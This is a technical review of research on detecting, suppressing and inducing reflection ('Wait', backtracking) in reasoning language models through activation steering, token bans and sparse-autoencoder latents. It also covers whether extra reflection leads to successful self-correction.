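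The classifier does barely better than guessing on QwQ-32B. It had few mistakes to learn from, because QwQ-32B makes few on GSM8K, but it scores best on the Qwen model, which makes almost as few. Steering also worked well in QwQ-32B, so a direction can control reflection without revealing much about whether the answer is right. In all three models, the researchers measured this at the end of the reasoning, after any reflection had happened. This could show that the model's final state is related to how well the reasoning went, but not that doubt triggered a particular "Wait". Together, the results make uncertainty a plausible contributor to reflection in the two distilled models, but provide little evidence about QwQ-32B.

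### What happened when another team tried ReflCtrl?

In *Reflection Steering*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) reran ReflCtrl at strength −0.48 to compare it with their own method. They used MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | ReflCtrl: tokens | ReflCtrl: accuracy | Hu and colleagues' method: tokens | Hu and colleagues' method: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
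| Qwen3-30B, MATH-500 | −13.9% | −1.0 | −21.8% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, GPQA-Diamond | −17.7% | −1.5 | −21.0% | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +2.4% | 0.0 | −6.6% | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | −2.3% | −1.5 | −9.6% | −1.5 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | −18.6% | −1.4 | −26.4% | −0.8 |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA-Diamond | −7.0% | −2.1 | −15.8% | −2.1 |

Both teams ran QwQ-32B on MATH-500 at this strength. ReflCtrl reduced token use by 18.6% in the rerun, compared with 14.1% in Yan and colleagues' tests, but accuracy also fell more, by 1.4 points compared with 0.48. With Qwen3-8B, which Yan and colleagues hadn't tested, it saved few or no tokens.

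Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they used ReflCtrl's default strength without tuning it for each model. Their setup must also have differed from Yan and colleagues' in some important way, because unsteered QwQ-32B scored 75.6% on MATH-500 in their tests and 93.06% in Yan and colleagues'. Still, the rerun is a reason not to assume that one strength will save a third of the tokens in every model.

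Hu and colleagues suspect that a plain difference in means mixes reflection with reasoning in general. They therefore remove from the vector whatever points along the average activation of all steps, reflective or not. They also replace addition with a partial ablation:

h′ = h − (1 − α)⟨h, d⟩d

Here d is the cleaned-up direction, scaled to length 1, and α runs from 0 to 1. At their usual setting of α = 0.7, the formula removes 30% of the activation's component along d. It leaves an activation with no component along d unchanged, whereas ReflCtrl would still shift it.

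Without the clean-up, the 30-billion-parameter model wrote 43.4% less on GPQA-Diamond instead of 20.9% less, but its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.2%. This fits the idea that the raw vector also suppresses useful reasoning. But the drop amounts to seven questions, and cutting twice as much text might have lowered accuracy with the cleaned-up vector too.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the data could rule out an accuracy change of more than 1 point in either direction, because a small, statistically insignificant drop doesn't prove that there was no loss if the test is too small to detect one. The MATH-500 results ruled out such a change, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.60 to +0.33 points. On GPQA-Diamond, the interval ran from −4.38 to +1.18, so a substantial loss remained possible. A further trial on 500 new mathematics problems saved 21.0% of tokens but couldn't rule out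 a loss of up to 1.69 points.

### Banning the words

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NoWait, which gives certain words a very low score at every step so that the model almost never chooses them. It doesn't edit the activations. The banned words include "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also "but", "however", "now" and "any", so the ban covers much more than reflection. The table shows accuracy before and after the ban, with the change in length in brackets. AMC is an easier competition than AIME.

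| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−29%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

The AIME tests have 30 problems each, so most of these changes amount to less than one problem per run. The ban did clearer damage elsewhere. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, lost 7.25 points on one test while writing 60% less. Three distilled Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to distillation, since Qwen3-32B learned through reinforcement learning and held up well. But the distilled models are also smaller, so this comparison can't show whether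 distillation or size caused the losses. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) argues that the ban can disrupt normal reasoning. Its method lets the model write such words and treats each one as a cue to check whether the reasoning so far is enough to answer.

A model can also check its work without these words. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned a similar list in two distilled Qwen models and used another language model to look for reflection in the answers. On GSM8K, almost all of the 7-billion-parameter model's reflective answers stayed reflective. In one answer, a model unable to write "wait" wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding" and reread the problem. Asking the model to avoid the words, instead of banning them, removed much of the reflection on GSM8K but made "wait" more common on another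 test.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, the ban raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three of four benchmarks and lowered it on GSM8K, from 91.2% to 89.5%. The gains may have come from shorter responses rather than better reasoning, because the researchers cut responses off at 4,096 tokens and a model that wrote less was more likely to reach an answer before the cutoff.

### Steering away from rechecking and switching

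*SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came before ReflCtrl and works in a similar way. It sorts steps into execution (working on the problem), reflection (checking) and transition (trying another approach). Its vector points from the average of the reflection and transition steps towards the average of the execution steps. SEAL adds this vector at the blank lines in a single layer.

Unlike ReflCtrl, SEAL raised accuracy in most tests, by up to 11 points on MATH-500. But the size of the gain depended on whether the model used greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely next token, or sampling, which selects a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. People normally run these models with sampling.

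| Model on MATH-500 | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 67.0% → 78.0% | 79.9% → 81.6% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 85.8% → 89.4% | 89.7% → 91.3% |
| QwQ-32B (preview version for greedy decoding) | 90.4% → 91.0% | 91.1% → 92.5% |

Switching from greedy decoding to sampling helped the smallest model more than SEAL did. Greedy decoding can make a model repeat itself until it reaches its output limit, and Chen and colleagues report that SEAL prevents endless rechecking. Much of SEAL's 11-point gain probably came from breaking such loops. With sampling, SEAL's gains were below 2 points on MATH-500 but still 2.6 to 6.6 points on programming problems.

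Chen and colleagues also compared SEAL with a penalty that lowers the scores of words like "wait" instead of banning them. With the penalty, the models wrote more reflection that avoided those words, while SEAL reduced that kind of reflection too. When they weakened execution steps instead, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.8% to 65.0%, so the choice of direction matters. The strongest suppression didn't always give the highest accuracy, which suggests that some of the checking was useful.

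### Steering towards shorter answers

A vector can also shorten reasoning without singling out reflection, as Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction did. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) paired each model's own long solutions to 50 problems with terse, mostly mathematical ones by GPT-4o. Their vector is the average difference between the activations at the ends of the short and long solutions. On MATH-500, it cut the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. It cut QwQ-32B's reasoning from 4,508 tokens to 2,222, while accuracy went from 93.8% to 94.2%.

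Azizi and colleagues' largest saving in tokens, 67.4%, was for the distilled Llama model on GSM8K, where ReflCtrl saved at most 48.5%. Most of that gap comes from the length of the unsteered model's output, which averaged 2,610 tokens in Azizi and colleagues' tests and 1,596 in the ReflCtrl tests. With steering, the averages were almost the same, at 850 and 821 tokens, and accuracy was 89.3% and 88.34%, respectively.

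Azizi and colleagues add their vector at every token, which had damaged accuracy in Yan and colleagues' experiments. They avoid this by limiting the vector's strength. They use a formula to estimate how much a given strength would change the model's next-word probabilities, then choose the largest strength that keeps the change within a small limit. At much higher strengths, answers kept getting shorter but accuracy dropped considerably. In the version published a year later, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) apply the limit while searching for the vector, and report reductions in length of up to 69.4% across five benchmarks with accuracy maintained.

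The long and short solutions differ in wording, notation and detail, as well as in the amount of rechecking. In the published examples, steering removes "Wait" and "Alternatively" but also a lot of ordinary explanation. Without counts of reflection before and after steering, we can't tell how much of the reduction in length comes from less checking and how much from plainer writing.

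## Can reflection be induced or increased from the inside?

Several teams have made reasoning models reflect more by adding a vector to their activations. The evidence on base models is less clear. Base models sometimes reflect when they continue text that calls for it, but the two main attempts to steer them measured different things and had seemingly opposite results.

### Can a model reflect before reasoning training?

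When DeepSeek released R1, it described reflection as a behaviour that emerged during reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* tests whether reflection appears earlier, using checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) that the developer of the OLMo-2 models published. The researchers tested 40 checkpoints with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters, all from pre-training, when the models were only learning to predict text.

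Each checkpoint received a problem and a flawed solution followed by "Wait," and continued from there. In grade-school mathematics, the planted errors were a changed number, a skipped step or a pointless extra step. The other problems covered logic, code and trivia. One 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, about a twentieth of the way through training, continued with "we forgot the cow!" and gave a new answer.

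In 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, the model got at least one problem right despite the planted error. This is easy to achieve, because some sets had thousands of problems and the paper counts every right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions a mistake. A stricter measure counts only responses that point out an error. On the grade-school problems, this rate rose with training (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the computing power used). The language model used to identify these responses missed 24% to 39% of those that people found, so the true rates were probably higher.

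The checkpoints had more trouble with their own mistakes. The researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size got wrong. Checkpoints with more training pointed out errors in their own work more often, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.88 across the six problem sets, but their accuracy rose less reliably, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.69. Reflection therefore seems to develop before self-correction, though the choice of questions also made correction unlikely because even the best checkpoint had initially failed them all.

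The researchers also varied the words they added to the flawed solutions. Some checkpoints saw nothing extra, some saw "Wait," and some saw "Wait, I made a mistake". The accuracy after "Wait," closely followed a formula:

accuracy after "Wait," = e × B + (1 − e) × A

Here e is how often the model points out an error after "Wait,", B is its accuracy after the full admission, and A is its accuracy when nothing is added and it doesn't mention an error. If e is 40%, B is 60% and A is 20%, the accuracy after "Wait," is 40% × 60% + 60% × 20% = 36%. This suggests that "Wait," helps by making the model more likely to point out an error, and that once it does, it performs about as well as if someone had told it there was one.

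Without such a cue, misleading reasoning earlier in the text led the checkpoints to give a higher probability to the wrong answer it supported than to the right one. The gap shrank with training and almost disappeared in some of the largest checkpoints.

### From 0.6% to 18.6%

The small Qwen model reflected in only 0.6% of its responses, or about three of 500. Zhu and colleagues print one example, in which the model writes that it will "reconsider" how two number patterns are related but doesn't correct itself, answering 2 when the right answer is 504.

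A small model might rarely reflect because its own reasoning seldom reaches a point where reflection would make sense. To provide such points, Zhu and colleagues had the distilled DeepSeek model solve the problems. They then cut off its text just before it wrote "wait" and let the Qwen model continue. The Qwen model now reflected in 18.6% of cases.

This shows that the model can produce reflection in a suitable context, but not that it would check its own work. A base model continues text in the same style, and these texts came from the DeepSeek model, which reflects in almost every response. The researchers also cut each text off just before a "wait". A useful control would cut the same texts off at points where the DeepSeek model continued without reflecting. If the Qwen model wrote "wait" equally often there, it would just be copying the style.

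The activations provide some evidence against pure copying. When Zhu and colleagues compared matched tokens, the Qwen model's activations just before "wait" clustered separately from the others, more clearly in later layers. So the base model seems to distinguish the moments when a reasoning model would reflect, even though it usually continues without reflecting.

### A push that depends on the activation

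Zhu and colleagues turned this difference into a steering vector v and applied their update, h′ = h + α⟨h, v⟩v. Multiplying both sides by v shows what happens to the amount of v already in an activation:

⟨h′, v⟩ = (1 + α‖v‖²)⟨h, v⟩

Here ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared entries of v. For the toy vector (3, −1, 0) from the pencil example, it is 9 + 1 + 0 = 10. The table shows ⟨h, v⟩ for two activations, one pointing towards reflection and one away from it.

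| Activation | No steering | α = +0.05 | α = −0.05 | α = −0.1 | α = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 5) | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| (0, 2, 5) | −2 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Steering meant to increase reflection can therefore reduce it at some tokens, as with the second activation. A small negative α shrinks both values towards zero, and α = −0.1 removes the direction completely (ablation). Below −0.1, the signs flip, so steering meant to suppress reflection instead pushes the model towards it at tokens where the activation originally pointed away from it.

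An update that depends on the activation could help if it adds reflection only where the model was already likely to reflect. But if ⟨h, v⟩ is positive for nearly all of a model's activations, the update behaves like ordinary steering with a varying strength. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often ⟨h, v⟩ is negative, so it's unclear which case applies to their models.

### Did the steered models reflect more?

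Zhu and colleagues compared steering with budget forcing, a technique from *s1: Simple test-time scaling* by Muennighoff and colleagues (2025). When a model is about to finish, the researcher adds the word "Wait" to its text and makes it continue. This changes the text the model reads without directly changing its activations. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500.

| Model | No intervention | Forcing "Wait" | Steering towards reflection |
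|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek 1.5B | 84.1%, 4,755 | 85.5%, 10,122 | 87.4%, 9,458 |
| Distilled DeepSeek 7B | 92.7%, 3,585 | 93.1%, 7,111 | 93.5%, 8,959 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.5%, 1,515 | 29.6%, 3,993 | 36.9%, 1,836 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8%, 1,294 | 46.0%, 3,986 | 56.8%, 2,671 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.0%, 1,613 | 40.1%, 3,771 | 57.7%, 2,887 |

Steering raised accuracy most in the three models without reasoning training. The larger Qwen model gained 12 percentage points, while the larger DeepSeek model gained 0.8 and wrote two and a half times as much.

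Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the steered Qwen models reflected, so we can't conclude that steering unlocked reflection in them. They could have measured this with the list of reflection words they used to find the 0.6% and 18.6% figures.

The gains are large compared with how rarely these models reflect. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose by 9.4 points, so for reflection to explain the whole gain, at least 9.4% of its responses would have to contain a successful correction that they lacked before. That would be a large increase for a model that had reflected in less than 1% of its responses, and its responses became only 21% longer.

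Forcing "Wait" also more than doubled the length of the smaller Qwen model's responses but raised its accuracy by only 2.1 points. If steering improved accuracy through extra checking, we might expect forced checking to improve it by more than that. However, a forced "Wait" comes after the model has finished its answer, whereas steering can affect the reasoning from the start.

The gains could also come from something simpler, such as working in smaller steps or finishing with an answer in the expected format. Format probably matters in these tests. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right, but the smaller Qwen model scored 5.7% without steering, which suggests that many of its responses contained no answer that could be graded. Steering also didn't help everywhere. It lowered the larger Qwen model's score on these questions from 16.2% to 14.8%.

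In the DeepSeek models, which reflect in most responses anyway, longer text is more plausibly a sign of more reflection. Steering beat forcing "Wait" for both models on all three tests. On AIME 2024, for example, the larger model scored 58.2% with steering, 54.5% with forcing and 55.8% with neither, and the steered responses were much shorter than the forced ones.

These numbers come from a table in the September 2025 preprint, and the preprint's text doesn't always match it. The text gives the larger Qwen model's gain as 44.6% to 56.6%, a minor discrepancy. But it also says suppressing reflection often cuts length by more than half, while the largest cut in the table is 32%. It reports a 12% gain from steering the smaller DeepSeek model on MATH-500, where the table shows 3.3 points. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published the work in a journal under the title *Probing and Controlling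 Self-Reflection in Language Models*.

### One direction in two models

Ward and colleagues steered a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and counted the words it wrote. They compared it with the reasoning model DeepSeek made from it. The reasoning model first solved problems from ten categories, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The researchers then ran the same texts through both models and computed a difference in means for each model from its activations at layer 10.

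The vectors came from activations before the word "Wait" and worked best when taken 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually around the start of the previous sentence. At that point the model hasn't yet written the sentence it is about to question, so the vector is less likely to capture only the word itself.

The vector from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the models appear to represent nearly the same thing.

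However, neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training reuses a direction the base model already has. On this view, the base model represents some feature of the text that makes backtracking appropriate, and training teaches it to backtrack in response.

The vector does more than push the model towards the word "wait". The logit lens shows that the base model's layer-10 vector doesn't favour "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers do favour such words but were less effective for steering. The vector also beat several alternatives, including random noise, the average activation, and vectors for ordinary deduction and for setting up the problem.

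Random noise also made the reasoning model write "wait" more often, while its text apparently stayed coherent. Perhaps the model has learned to recheck when its activations are unusual. If so, part of any steering vector's effect could come from the disturbance it causes. But the backtracking vector had a much larger effect than noise, so its direction still matters.

The direction also doesn't explain backtracking by itself. It was active across much of the text, including places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. Steering worked at moderate strengths but not small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect that the model combines several such signals.

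Ward and colleagues' measure may have missed some reflection in the base model, because it counts only "wait" and "hmm". The Qwen model in Zhu and colleagues' example wrote "reconsider", so a base model could reflect in other words and score zero. The two papers also steered different models. Zhu and colleagues say that models without reasoning training responded best to moderate steering at several layers, whereas Ward and colleagues steered one layer. Both results can therefore be right, since steering might help a base model answer questions without making it reflect, or make it reflect in words that Ward and colleagues didn't count. Having people or another language model check the steered responses for reflection would help decide between these explanations.

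The reasoning model in this experiment learned by imitating R1, whose chains of thought are full of "Wait", so it saw many examples of when to write the word. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily teach the same response. Kou and colleagues found that most models trained with reinforcement learning still almost never wrote "wait" if their base models hardly used it.

### Turning backtracking up and down

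Once a model has learned to backtrack, steering can make it do so either more or less often. Venhoff and colleagues tested this in three distilled DeepSeek models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks, from logic problems to riddles, and GPT-4o label the sentences in the models' answers. For example, in an answer to a riddle about what has cities but no houses, "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that *displays* cities" counts as backtracking because the model drops the idea of a real city.

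For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer, then estimated how much each vector would change the model's next-word probabilities. They steered at the layer with the largest estimated effect, excluding early layers where the vectors mostly reflected particular words. For backtracking, this was layer 12, 17 or 29, depending on the model.

In all three models, tested on 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased the share of text that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share. An earlier version by Venhoff and colleagues reported consistent results in two models. The vector for expressing uncertainty pointed in a somewhat similar direction to the backtracking vector, which fits with Cheng and colleagues' finding that pushing a model towards doubt makes it recheck more.

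The experiment doesn't show whether the extra backtracking was useful, because Venhoff and colleagues didn't report accuracy. They also stopped responses at 1,000 tokens, but distilled models often write several thousand on hard problems. A steered model might have backtracked early and reached the limit before recovering. GPT-4o provided both the labels used to build the vectors and those used to judge them, so any consistent mistakes would affect both.

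*Steering Self-Evaluation* (Hegde, 2025) tested whether a self-evaluation vector taken from one kind of problem works on others. The paper defines self-evaluation as a model's assessment of its own reasoning steps. The vector came from a small DeepSeek model's answers to mathematics problems in English.

| Problems | Self-evaluation without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| English mathematics | 1% | 16% |
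| Spanish mathematics | 1% | 9% |
| Medicine, in English | 60% | 74% |

The vector worked in all three settings, though less well in Spanish. The 1% starting rate is surprising, since Zhu and colleagues found reflection in almost every response from a distilled DeepSeek model of the same size. The two papers must measure different things, and Hegde's self-evaluation is probably much narrower. Subtracting the vector made the model sound more confident and hedge less, but the poster gives no rate for this change.

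Zhu and colleagues also found that what their vectors represent isn't specific to one subject. A vector derived from science questions raised the smaller DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.1% to 86.4%, nearly as much as the vector derived from mathematics problems did.

### Choosing a strategy with latents

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to separate backtracking from behaviours that often accompany it, such as rereading the question or trying a new method. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, they trained sparse autoencoders with 65,536 latents on the last layer of two 8-billion-parameter models, the distilled Llama model and Qwen3-8B. They then looked for latents that produce one of five strategies, including backtracking and checking an answer with a different method.

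They chose the latents in two steps. First, they listed words that are common when a model uses each strategy, such as "earlier", "previous" and "initial" for backtracking. They kept a latent only if at least two of the ten words it promoted most were on the list, which ruled out more than 99% of the latents. Second, they steered with each remaining latent on 50 partly finished answers to old AIME problems and picked the one that most often produced the strategy.

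The chosen latents were tested by having a model continue an answer for 512 tokens with and without steering. Steering counted as successful if at least two of three language models judged that the steered text used the strategy more often. The table shows the success rates for backtracking.

| Method | Llama, AIME | Llama, GPQA | Qwen3, AIME | Qwen3, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the listed words likelier | 30% | 29% | 39% | 40% |
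| Inserting an instruction | 21% | 35% | 12% | 17% |
| Difference-in-means vector | 67% | 61% | 55% | 80% |
| Latent | 69% | 78% | 78% | 81% |

Steering with the latent and steering with the vector both induced backtracking much more reliably than the instruction did. The latent worked clearly better than the vector in two of the four comparisons and about as well in the other two. Its advantage was larger for checking with a different method, where it succeeded in 70% to 93% of cases, compared with 48% to 55% for the vector.

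These percentages are the share of cases in which the steered text backtracks more than the unsteered text, not the share of responses that backtrack. This would sometimes happen by chance even if steering only changed the wording. Steering with a randomly chosen latent would show how often. Without that comparison, the 30% to 40% success rate for making the words more likely could be close to chance.

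Fang and colleagues argue that their latents do more than make certain words more likely. In one example, a model is testing different values of *m*. When the researchers made words like "another" more likely, the model wrote the garbled phrase "let me check m=another value" and continued as before. When they steered with the latent, the model wrote that it could think of another approach.

That is a real difference in behaviour, but it doesn't show that the latent changed the model's reasoning before it wrote anything. The researchers steered at the last layer, so no later layers could process the added vector, and it could only change which words came next. A latent changes the scores of the whole vocabulary, which probably explains why it produces a sensible sentence while raising the scores of a few words produces a garbled one. Any change in strategy would then come from the model reading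 the new sentence it had written.

Ward and colleagues' vector seems to work less directly. It acts at layer 10 and doesn't itself promote words like "wait", so later layers must turn it into backtracking. Fang and colleagues' first selection step would probably have rejected it, because that step looks for latents that promote such words. They report that useful latents are rare in early layers, but their search would miss early latents that work indirectly.

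Subtracting the same latents can also make a model use a strategy less. When the researchers subtracted the latent for checking with a different method, the Llama model used that strategy about 9 times per AIME answer instead of 13. It also wrote 14% less and solved one fewer of the 30 problems.

### What does forcing "Wait" achieve?

Fang and colleagues also measured how often a model corrects a wrong answer after a forced "Wait". They collected wrong answers from the same two models, added "wait" at the end of the reasoning, and let the models continue. In some runs, they steered the continuation. For comparison, they used a new prompt to ask the models to reflect on their answer and try again. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each method corrected.

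| Model and test | Prompt to reflect | "Wait" alone | "Wait" and vector | "Wait" and latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH-500 | 14% | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| Llama, AIME 2025 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Llama, GPQA | 3% | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3, MATH-500 | 10% | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 4% | 7% | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 7% | 5% | 8% | 12% |

On average, "Wait" alone fixed about one wrong answer in ten, and steering with a latent raised that share by 7 percentage points. Fang and colleagues call this an improvement in accuracy, but they tested only wrong answers. The same intervention might make some right answers wrong, so the effect on a model's overall score could be smaller or even negative.

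Some of the latent's advantage may come from choosing the right strategy rather than from more backtracking or a stronger push to reflect. A small network chose among fifteen latents for the five strategies, depending on the problem. It had learned from thousands of other problems which latents tended to lead to a right answer. If the model had misread the question, for example, the network might choose a latent that makes the model reread it.

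Adding extra "Wait"s can partly make up for less training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* added the word twice so that less-trained checkpoints could solve as many problems as stronger ones, though the less-trained checkpoints had to write more to do so.

The timing of reflection may matter as well as the amount. *CyclicReflex* (2026) alternately raises and lowers the scores of reflection words while the model writes, instead of adding "Wait" at the end. It reports higher accuracy than forcing "Wait" on tests of mathematics, science and programming, in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Like forcing, the method acts on the model's words, not its activations, but it uses no more computation per token than normal generation.

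## Does more reflection lead to more successful correction?

Getting a model to try again is easier than making the new attempt succeed. McKenzie and colleagues steered models off topic and measured both how often they started again and how often the new attempt improved the answer. A prompt made one model start again about four times as often, and training increased a smaller model's new attempts even more, but neither method made the new attempts more likely to improve the answer.

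### Pushing a model off topic

The researchers asked models 38 everyday questions, such as how to calculate probability or darn a sock, and boosted a latent for an unrelated topic while the model answered. They left out latents with abstract labels because models struggle to recognise steering with those latents as abnormal.

Weak steering did little, and very strong steering turned the text into nonsense, so the researchers looked for a strength for each latent at which first attempts would average 30 points out of 100. Without steering, the models averaged 88 to 92.

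Claude 4.5 Haiku acted as the judge. It counted a new attempt only where the model explicitly started over, for instance with "Wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the boosted topic. The attempt rate is the share of responses with more than one attempt. The recovery rate is the share of all responses in which the model tried again and improved its score:

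recovery rate = attempt rate × success rate of new attempts

In one response, researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it was explaining probability. It told the reader to stand with their feet together and count each "zap" they felt. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an actual explanation of probability, which raised its score from 0 to 75. The new explanation still mentioned Snell's law, from optics, so a recovery can be incomplete.

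### Which models recover?

With steering, Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. The other four models, a Llama with 8 billion parameters and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion, each recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, no model started again in any of 7,892 responses, so the steering must have led to the new attempts. Vectors built from Wikipedia article titles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6% in Llama-3.3-70B, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

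The 70-billion-parameter model may have done best for reasons other than its size. Its training also differed, and the researchers steered it at a layer 41% of the way through the model, compared with 48% to 62% for the others. They chose that layer because it gave better results, and they suspect steering early gives later layers more opportunity to correct the disturbance.

The smaller models may also have returned to the question without announcing it. The researchers tried a second judging method that counted such returns, but it gave gradual changes of topic much higher scores than a human did, so they dropped it.

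### More attempts, similar success

The table shows the results of changing how often Llama-3.3-70B tried again. The last column is the recovery rate divided by the attempt rate.

| Condition, all with steering | Attempt rate | Recovery rate | Success rate of new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| 26 selected latents ablated | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| 26 random latents ablated | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |
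| Instruction to watch for drift | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |

The researchers selected the 26 latents by comparing answers paired with their own questions to answers paired with the wrong questions. Ablating these latents reduced the number of responses with a new attempt from about 360 to 270, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Ablating random latents that were similarly active didn't reduce the number.

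Of the 26 latents, 18 were more active when the answer didn't fit the question and 8 were less active, yet ablating either group alone seemed to reduce recoveries on 20 new questions. The latents therefore don't form a simple off-topic detector. This test was too small to confirm the main result, since the model recovered in about 12 of 239 responses normally and 9 of 238 with all 26 ablated.

The instruction was to "stop and force yourself to get back on track" if the model noticed itself going off topic. This roughly quadrupled both correction attempts and recoveries. More reflection therefore produced more successful corrections in total, although the success rate per attempt stayed about the same.

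But trying again carried little risk because the first attempts were so poor. They averaged only 26 points without the instruction, and a retry can hardly score lower than an attempt near zero. On ordinary questions, many first answers are right, so a model that reconsiders more often also has more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Can training raise the success rate?

McKenzie and colleagues next trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to correct itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote example answers that went off topic, followed by an admission of the mistake and a fresh attempt. One answer about adding fractions drifted into Roman aqueducts. The researchers trained the model to reproduce only the text from the admission onwards, so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. They mixed these examples with normal answers in nine proportions, from 10% to 90%, and readjusted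 the steering strength for each trained model.

Training on more correction examples made the model try again more often under steering, but the success rate of those attempts stayed about the same. McKenzie and colleagues report on their project page that training raised the recovery rate from 0.4% to as much as 18.3%, and that increase came from additional attempts.

The model may have learned to announce a correction without learning to make one. Or it may have known how to answer, but the steering kept disrupting its new attempts. The second explanation is more plausible because the training examples used the same 38 questions as the main experiment, so the model had practised good answers to them. Training the model while steering it could show whether it can learn to overcome the steering, but the researchers haven't tried this.

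*First Try Matters* found a similar pattern without steering. Researchers trained two models on solutions to about 6,000 mathematics problems, varying the share of solutions that corrected a wrong answer from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, neither model became steadily more likely to follow a wrong answer with a right one. The rate ranged from 5.0% to 5.9% for the Llama model and from 3.6% to 4.6% for the Qwen model. Kumar and colleagues' method, which rewarded models for correcting their own mistakes, did raise the number of corrections on programming problems. Training can therefore help, but copying examples of correction may not be enough.

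Spontaneous changes of approach don't seem to help much either. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that models switched strategy partway through 6.3% of more than a million responses. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters got 28.2% of mathematics answers right when it switched and 66.1% when it didn't. Part of such a gap arises because models switch more often on harder problems. For a smaller Qwen model, controlling for the problem reduced the gap from about 18 percentage points to 8.

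When the researchers prompted the smaller model to reconsider, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. By their counts, it corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy improved because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

### Does the model monitor its own activations?

A model that interrupts itself with "Wait, I made a mistake!" might have detected the disturbance in its activations, or just that its text so far didn't answer the question. McKenzie and colleagues tested the second, simpler explanation. They gave the same model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses as the start of its answer, then let it continue without steering.

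| Condition | Started again | Success rate of new attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic text, no steering | 7.0% to 13.5% | About 95% |
| Steering throughout | 2% to 3% | About 50% |

The unsteered model started again more often, although nothing was disturbing its activations, so reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a new attempt. The steered rate is lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because this experiment required long off-topic passages, which excluded responses where the model had corrected itself early.

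The difference in success also helps explain the training result. Once the steering stopped, 95% of new attempts were better than the old ones, so the model could usually answer the question. Continued steering seems to have made half of the attempts fail. The 95% figure comes from only about 70 new attempts, but the gap in success rates is large.

After a new start, the model sometimes stays on topic even though the steering continues. Another control tested whether the text it has just written could be enough to keep it on topic. The researchers used 447 recoveries to compare how relevant the text was in three conditions. Steered text with nothing before it scored 8.7. A steered continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering scored 30.4. The text that the model had originally written after correcting itself scored 54.5.

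On-topic text to continue from thus explains about 22 of the 46 points, or roughly half, by which the natural recoveries beat the first condition. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may provide better context than a generic passage, or that the act of correcting may activate other internal mechanisms.

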